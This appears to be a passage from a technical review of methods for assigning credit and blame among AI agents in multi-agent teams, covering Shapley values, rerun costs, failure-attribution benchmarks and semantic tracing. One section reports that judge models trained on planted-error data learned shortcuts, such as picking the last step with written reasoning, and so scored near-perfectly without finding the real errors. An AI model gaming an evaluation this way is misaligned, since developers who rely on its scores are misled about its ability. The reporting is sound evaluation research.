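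The credits also helped with training. A two-agent team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 74.5% for the better of two other methods. These agents had to keep each message within 512 tokens. In a separate test with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team solved 88.5% and the C3-trained team 89.5%. Much of the gain under the tighter limit may therefore have come from learning to write shorter messages.

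Like COMA scores, C3 credits average zero for each agent. They show which of a planner's messages were better than its usual ones, but not how much the planner adds to the team. Removing an agent measures the value of its presence, which is the right quantity for someone who wants to know the agent's contribution. Chen and colleagues criticise removal for measuring this rather than the value of the agent's message, and they call the difference "bias".

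In their own experiment, for example, they deleted the first agent's message from a three-agent mathematics team on 150 questions. On the 52 questions where that message seemed to matter most, deleting it lowered the success rate by only 2 percentage points on average. Replacing the message with a neutral placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable difference.

### Shapley values as training rewards

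A developer could also use reruns to divide the team's reward among its members during training, as Yang, Mallick and colleagues propose for successful runs. An agent's Shapley value, and so its reward, may be negative if the team does better without the agent. To divide this reward among the agent's messages, an AI judge would label each one +1, 0 or −1 based on whether it pushed in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution. An agent with a negative value would therefore lose most for the messages labelled +1.

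The researchers did not test the scheme. The judge's labels would reintroduce the biases of AI judges, even if the Shapley values came from real reruns. Anyone using the scheme would also have to repeat the reruns throughout training, since an agent's contribution changes as it and its teammates learn.

### How many runs it takes

Five agents can form $2^5 = 32$ combinations, counting the empty team. At 100 runs each, a full set of Shapley values takes 3,200 runs. If each combination succeeds half the time, the difference between two of them has a standard error of

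$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}} \approx 0.07,$$

or about 7 percentage points. An agent that raises the success rate by 5 points would be hard to tell from one that does nothing.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

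runs of each combination. Leave-one-out scores for five agents need six combinations, or about 9,400 runs. All 32 combinations would take about 50,000.

The Shapley value is less wasteful than this suggests, because every run helps to estimate every agent's value. With 100 runs of each combination, the standard error of one agent's Shapley value is about 2.3 points, not 7. If a developer spent the same 3,200 runs on the six leave-one-out combinations, the standard error of each score would be about 3.1 points. The Shapley value requires many runs mainly because the number of combinations doubles with each new agent. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, so running each one once would take about a third of those 3,200 runs. Lu and colleagues found that leave-one-out scoring used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than methods that tested many combinations, but they did not hold the precision of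 the scores equal.

Giving both teams the same tasks reduces noise in the comparison, because some tasks are easy for both teams and others are hard for both. If the two teams' results have a correlation of 0.6, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 630 runs instead of about 1,570. The runs should also cover many tasks, because we learn little about how a team will do on other tasks by repeating the same one.

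C3 saves some work by reusing the part of the trace before the changed message. But in a chain of ten agents, trying four alternatives for every message and continuing the run four times from each requires 760 messages per task, compared with ten in the original run.

### Changes to everything that follows

Jiang and colleagues object that a rerun changes far more than the agent under test. If a developer removes the planner, the coder reads a different context and writes a different program, and the tester then finds different errors. Rerunning the team adds cost and randomness, and the developer is no longer examining the run that produced the original result.

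Chen and colleagues regard these later changes as part of the effect that a rerun should measure. This is convincing when the question is what an agent adds. If a developer deleted the plan but kept every later message unchanged, the program would still pass its tests, and the planner would get no credit even if the coder could not have written the program without the plan.

Wolpert and Tumer describe a road network that illustrates the same point. Six drivers share two routes, and each trip costs 83. After the city opens a shortcut, the drivers change their routes until each trip costs 92. The shortcut raises the cost only because the drivers change their routes, so if we assumed that their routes stayed fixed, we would conclude that it had no effect.

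Jiang and colleagues' objection is stronger when the question is about a single run. Suppose a coder writes a program that a spare coder would otherwise have written equally well. Removing the first coder in a rerun doesn't lower the team's score, even though that coder wrote the program the customer is using. If the customer wants to know who wrote it, the trace of the original run is better evidence than a rerun.

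Randomness can also make a single rerun misleading. If a team succeeds half the time, about half of the reruns without the planner will fail even if the planner is useless. A developer who sees one successful run and one failed rerun may conclude that the planner was essential. The developer therefore needs to compare multiple reruns without the planner to multiple reruns of the unchanged team.

Finally, the developer must be able to restore the original conditions. For Chen and colleagues' method, these include the contents of the agents' memory and the results of their tools. If something is random, such as a simulated customer's order, the developer can draw it again, though this adds noise. But restoring the text of a conversation does not cancel an order that an agent has placed or bring back yesterday's version of a website. For tasks like these, the developer needs a copy of the environment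 that can be reset along with the agents.

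## Finding contributions and errors in the record of a single run

Developers sometimes have to work from the trace of the original run, because a rerun cannot undo an order that an agent has already placed or show who wrote the program that a customer is using. Teachers have always had to work from whatever record a team leaves, and shared documents, code repositories and chat programs now give them a much fuller one.

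### What activity logs add to students' ratings

Teammates' ratings depend on memory and opinion, and a log can correct both. It might show that a student whom everyone rates as reliable first opened the team's spreadsheet the night before the deadline. *From Data to Action* (2026) reports interviews with 10 instructors and 16 students, and a survey of 51 students, about using logs from tools such as GitHub, Google Docs and Slack to assess teamwork. Many students already used these logs to check the project's progress and whether everyone was doing a fair share.

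Instructors and students also saw serious weaknesses in the logs. Logs omit work done offline and contain little information about the quality of work. Joint work is recorded under the name of the "scribe" who typed it, and students can game the logs.

Suppose three students agree on their company's prices over lunch, and one of them types up the decision in 900 words. The next day, another student notices an extra zero in the production order and deletes it, which saves the company from making far more than it can sell. In the log, the typist has 900 words, the second student has one deleted character, and the third has nothing. Counting edits instead of words would be no better, because a student can save one paragraph in twenty pieces.

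The researchers suggest letting students annotate their own logs, so that the typist could note that all three had worked out the prices. This would correct the record, but it would depend on students' honesty, as ratings do. The study collected opinions, so it does not show whether grades based on logs would be more accurate than grades based on ratings.

A team of AI agents leaves a complete trace if the software saves every message and tool call, because agents, unlike students, can't talk outside the software. But message length is no better a measure of an agent's contribution than word count is of a student's. A person or program still has to read the trace and work out which messages mattered.

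### The step that decided the failure

Most research on reading traces concerns failed runs. In failure attribution, a judge, usually a language model, reads the trace of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. Suppose a team has to report how fast a company's sales grew this year:

1. The planner asks the researcher for this year's sales.
2. The researcher opens last year's file by mistake.
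3. The researcher sends the figures to the analyst.
4. The analyst correctly calculates a growth rate from the wrong figures.
5. The reviewer, whose job is to check the sources, approves the result.
6. The writer delivers the wrong answer.

The usual definition of the decisive step comes from Who&When, a set of failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. As Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, it is the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run:

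$$i^* = \min\{\,i : \text{the run succeeds if the agent at step } i \text{ acts correctly}\,\}.$$

Correcting either step 2 or step 5 would have rescued the sales report, since at step 5 the reviewer would have sent the figures back. Step 2 comes first, so the researcher is responsible. *ReCast* (2026) points out that the other steps may still contain errors.

Researchers score judges on step accuracy and agent accuracy, both defined in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge names the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the judge names a step taken by the right agent, even if it is the wrong step.

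Under this definition, people can disagree about whether the planner also made an error, since it could have prevented the failure by telling the researcher to check the file's date. Liao and colleagues therefore look for a minimal repair to each step. The Who&When annotators did not rerun the teams, so their labels are expert judgements about what a correction would have done.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They look for the point at which failure became inevitable, and they consider a run recoverable while a later agent still has the job of catching the error. By this rule, the reviewer is responsible for the wrong sales report, at step 5. The same answer from a judge could therefore be right under one rule and wrong under the other.

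### How well judges do on Who&When

Who&When contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled the team, and these runs average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and average 51.6 steps. Most of the tasks are questions that require web searches, files or calculations.

In some tests the judge also receives the correct answer to the team's task. This tells the judge what the team should have found, but not which agent went wrong. Developers often don't have the answer, so scores without it are closer to ordinary use. Here are some results, with agent accuracy before the slash and step accuracy after it:

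| Method | Judge's model | Correct answer supplied? | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | No | 29.1% / 19.1% | 12.0% / 4.2% |
| Whole trace in one prompt | GPT-4o | No | 59.5% / 15.9% | 48.3% / 5.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 66.7% / 50.0% | 74.1% / 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 71.4% / 52.4% | 65.5% / 32.8% |

With a single prompt, GPT-4o was good at naming the agent responsible for a failure but no better than chance at naming the step. Liao and colleagues improved on this by giving the model a procedure. The model starts from the wrong final answer and follows the information in it back through the trace. Then it reads forward and marks where each error arose, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and for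 each one the model considers whether a small repair would have made the run succeed.

Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, also work backwards from the result. Their program follows handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers and phrases that recur in different messages. It then shows the judge the connected steps in detail and a short overview of the rest.

Over all 184 runs, Liao and colleagues' method identifies the right agent in 69.0% and the right step in 44.6%. Luo and colleagues' figures are 69.6% and 46.2%. The gap between agent and step accuracy is about 24 percentage points overall, 17 to 19 for the short runs and 33 to 41 for the long ones, where each agent acts many times and a judge has more chances to pick the right agent at the wrong step. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports higher overall figures, 72.3% and 50.0%, for a method that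 first filters out irrelevant parts of the trace.

These numbers are a weak basis for ranking the best methods. In Luo and colleagues' tests with Claude Sonnet 5.5, their method beat the next best in step accuracy by only four runs out of 184. Scores also depend heavily on the setup. A method called CHIEF has a published step accuracy of 29.3% on the long runs, but it reached only 13.8% and 10.3% when Luo and colleagues reran it with two newer models and supplied the correct answers.

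Better models may matter as much as better procedures. Zheng and colleagues simply prompted recent models and found that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of long runs and the right step in 35.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of short runs. These scores roughly match those of the specialised methods, but judging from the percentages, the test covered only about 28 long runs and 63 short ones.

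### Longer traces and missing inputs

Luo and colleagues also tested their method on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, without supplying the answers. Using GLM-5.3-Flash, the method identified the right agent in 52.3% of runs and the exact step in 23.6%, the highest step accuracy of the nine methods they compared. Its answer was within five steps of the right one in only 36.2% of runs, so a developer would still have to look elsewhere most of the time. The method cost less than putting the whole trace into one prompt, because it used about 22,000 tokens per run instead of 52,000.

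A judge may also fail because the trace is incomplete. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In the sales example, such a record would not show whether the researcher had misread the request or the planner had asked for the wrong year. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, developers cannot reliably identify the error from outputs alone.

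They collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs, outputs and settings. Their judge, an agent that could search the trace, named the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. When they hid the inputs and settings, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Step accuracy fell proportionally more, probably because knowing an agent's job is often enough to suspect it, but showing that a particular action was wrong requires knowing what the agent had been told.

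All of those scores were measured with the correct answer supplied. Without it, the judge's agent accuracy fell from 65.9% to 59.1% and its step accuracy from 30.3% to 26.1%. Letting the judge test its choice of step by rerunning the team from that step raised step accuracy by only 3 points with the answer and 1.5 points without it.

### Judges that learn the wrong lesson

Labelling failed runs by hand is slow, so some researchers cause failures deliberately. They take a run and tell one agent to make a mistake at a chosen step. If the team then fails, they label that step as the decisive error. *CatchBench* (2026) describes the largest such collection, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 runs involving text, images and video.

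Artificial errors can be easy to spot from the wording of a step, even without the rest of the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting program on runs of ALFAgent, a system in Who&When Pro that plays a text-based game. The program read each step separately, so it could not detect, for example, that an agent said it was ready to put away a book it had not found. It still identified the step containing the error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole trace, did so in 58.8%.

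An even simpler shortcut was to look for the last step with written reasoning. In 310 of the 311 runs, the way the researchers planted the error also caused the agent's written reasoning to stop right after it, so anyone could find the error without reading the text.

Xu and Gao then trained four small language models on these labels, and all four scored at least 99.7%. But when they added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost at most 9 points. A developer who chose a judge by its score on the original runs would have picked one of the four trained models, which had learned the shortcut.

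The mix of artificial and natural errors can also determine which judge scores higher. On another collection, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a word-counting program each found 50.3% of the errors. The program found 65.7% of the artificial errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The two tied because AFTraj's makers used 108 artificial errors and 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 is the better choice for a developer who wants to find the errors agents make naturally.

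Judges can also use shortcuts on natural failures. The decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early in the run, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), so a judge could do fairly well by favouring early steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with rules that ignore the content, such as always naming the first, middle or last step, and crediting the method only for its improvement over the best of these rules.

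This comparison would help to interpret another result from Zheng and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small language models as they read a trace. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best way of prompting the same model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. That may be right, but the classifier was trained on labelled runs, so it could also have learned where in a run the labelled errors usually occur.

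In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Li and colleagues (2026) find errors without training on labels. They score each step by comparing how likely it is under two versions of a model, one from before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and one from after. A step that is much less likely under the later version is probably a poor one, and they name the step with the lowest score as the error. On the long Who&When runs, this did about as well as AgenTracer, a model trained to find errors. The method requires access to both versions of the model, which companies seldom release.

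### When experts disagree about the error

The accuracy figures count only one step as correct, but experts don't always agree on which one. Chen, Wang and colleagues' annotators first labelled the runs independently. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. The published labels don't show which cases were in doubt, and a judge is marked wrong if it gives the answer an expert abandoned in discussion.

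Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have several valid explanations. Suppose a team could answer a question by searching the web or writing a program, and it starts by writing a program, which has a bug. An expert who thinks the team should have searched first will blame the decision to write a program, while one who considers the program a reasonable start will blame the bug.

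To measure how much experts disagree, In and colleagues had three of them mark every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs. The marking took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and just one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert blames a step, another given expert also blames it only about 48% of the time.

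This is strong evidence that experts differ about which steps contributed to a failure, but weaker evidence against naming one decisive step, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. Suppose the first expert marks only step 2, the second marks steps 2 and 5, and the third marks steps 2 and 6. They agree on only one of the three marked steps, but all would name step 2 as the earliest. Failed runs do often contain many errors. *CatchBench* mentions TRAIL, a collection of 148 traces in which annotators found 841 errors, nearly six per trace.

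In and colleagues propose that judges rank the suspicious steps instead of naming one. The best ranking starts with the steps that all three experts marked. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs of the hand-designed team and 0.79 on the other runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random guessing. Combining Claude with two OpenAI models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

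In and colleagues conclude that earlier research underestimated language models because it accepted only one answer. They are probably right that some answers counted as wrong were reasonable. But their scale also gives credit for partly correct rankings, so any judge, even one that guesses, scores higher on it than on step accuracy. Claude's 0.44 is about 3.4 times the score for guessing, while Liao and colleagues' step accuracy on their long runs is nearly eight times the rate for guessing.

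In some newer tests, more than one answer counts as correct. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several correct answers. A short ranked list of suspects is also more useful to a developer than a single name, because the first suspect is wrong about half the time even on short runs.

### Tracing credit through a single run

Failure attribution looks for the cause of a bad result. To find out who supplied the good parts of a result, Jiang and colleagues trace each of them back to its sources. They call their approach Semantic Cooperative Games. It needs a list of scored points that the final output should contain, like a teacher's marking scheme. The method then has three steps:

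1. For each point that the output contains, a language model finds the earlier statements that it came from, then the sources of those statements, and so on back to the start. The model also notes which agent made each connection.
2. From these connections, a program works out which sets of agents were sufficient to produce the point, and drops any set that includes agents it doesn't need.
3. The program divides the value of the point among the agents with the Shapley formula, and adds up each agent's shares.

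In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, four agents handle a patient with chest pain. Agent A extracts the patient's details and symptoms from the medical record. B uses them to diagnose a heart attack and concludes from the patient's low weight that the dose of one drug should be halved. C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the record. D combines the diagnosis and the dose into a prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and the prescription 20.

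A and B together were enough for the diagnosis, and so was C alone. If $x_A$ is 1 when A takes part and 0 when A does not, and likewise for the others, this condition becomes

$$x_A x_B + x_C - x_A x_B x_C.$$

The last term prevents double counting when all three take part. The agents in each term share its value equally. C therefore gets $10 \times (1 - \tfrac{1}{3}) = 6.67$ points, and A and B get $10 \times (\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3}) = 1.67$ each.

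The prescription needs a diagnosis, the dose and D's work. Only A and B together can supply the dose, and they can also supply the diagnosis, so C is unnecessary. A, B and D share the 20 points equally.

| Agent | Diagnosis | Prescription | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| B | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| C | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| D | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The method treats identical statements by different agents as one. C therefore gets no credit for the prescription, even if D read only C's diagnosis. This is reasonable for determining whom the team needed, but a developer who wants to know whose words ended up in the prescription would have to examine the connections directly.

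### How accurate the tracing is

The tracing method came closest to exact Shapley values in the earlier comparison with an AI judge and leave-one-out scores, with a rank correlation of 0.814. In that test of three medical agents, it used 85.7% fewer model calls than the exact calculation, because three agents can form seven teams and the method examines only one of them ($1 - \tfrac{1}{7} = 85.7\%$). Asking an AI judge to divide the credit reduces calls by the same amount, so the tracing method's advantage over the judge is accuracy. With four agents, the reduction rises to 93.3%, but the correlation falls to 0.665, still higher than the judge's 0.499.

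Jiang and colleagues prove that their values equal the ordinary Shapley values if the score depends only on which agents take part and not on their order, the trace shows everything relevant, and no agent's text hides or cancels another's. The medical test met these conditions by design, because the agents worked separately. Teams whose members argue and revise each other's work often won't meet them. The method can still produce values for such teams, but they aren't guaranteed to match the Shapley values.

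The method also assumes that a language model can separate the relevant statements and identify their sources. Jiang and colleagues checked 160 of the connections by deleting the supposed source from what the agent had read and asking the agent to write its message again. The statement linked to that source appeared 96% of the time with the source and 2% without it. By their criteria, 149 of the 160 connections were real. The check doesn't show how many real connections the model missed.

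Some misses change the agents' scores substantially. In one medical case, A and B both recognised a tropical skin disease, which was worth 7 points. The marking scheme asked for it as a possibility, and the model rejected B's answer because B had stated it as a fact, so A got all 7 points instead of 3.5. In another case, the team lost 9 points for failing to advise clearly against an unproven treatment. None of the three agents had given clear advice against it, but the method put the whole penalty on B, who had at least mentioned that the evidence was weak. Omissions shared by all the agents are hard to attribute because the record contains no statement to trace them to.

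Different models also draw the connections differently. Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis of 200 runs with four other models in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the most extreme case, the two models' connections overlapped by only 6%, mostly because one model split the reasoning into finer steps. The agents' rankings were much more stable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, so they are more trustworthy than the exact scores.

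A trace also cannot show what would have happened otherwise. For example, it can show who wrote a program, but finding out whether a spare coder would have written it equally well requires a rerun.

### Small contributions, large failures

Jiang and colleagues planted errors in one agent's work at a time and found that the errors usually did the most damage when they were in the work of the agents that had contributed most. Across four kinds of team, which summarised meetings, answered questions about financial tables, applied legal rules and gave medical advice, the rankings of agents by contribution and by damage had an average correlation of 0.87 for medium and large errors and 0.61 for small ones.

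The exceptions were agents that supplied little content but controlled what happened to the other agents' content. Suppose a fifth agent in the medical team copies the finished prescription into the pharmacy's system. It adds no information, so it would get little or no credit, but if it misplaces a decimal point, the patient could get ten times the dose. A developer who used contribution scores to decide which agents to check would not check this one.
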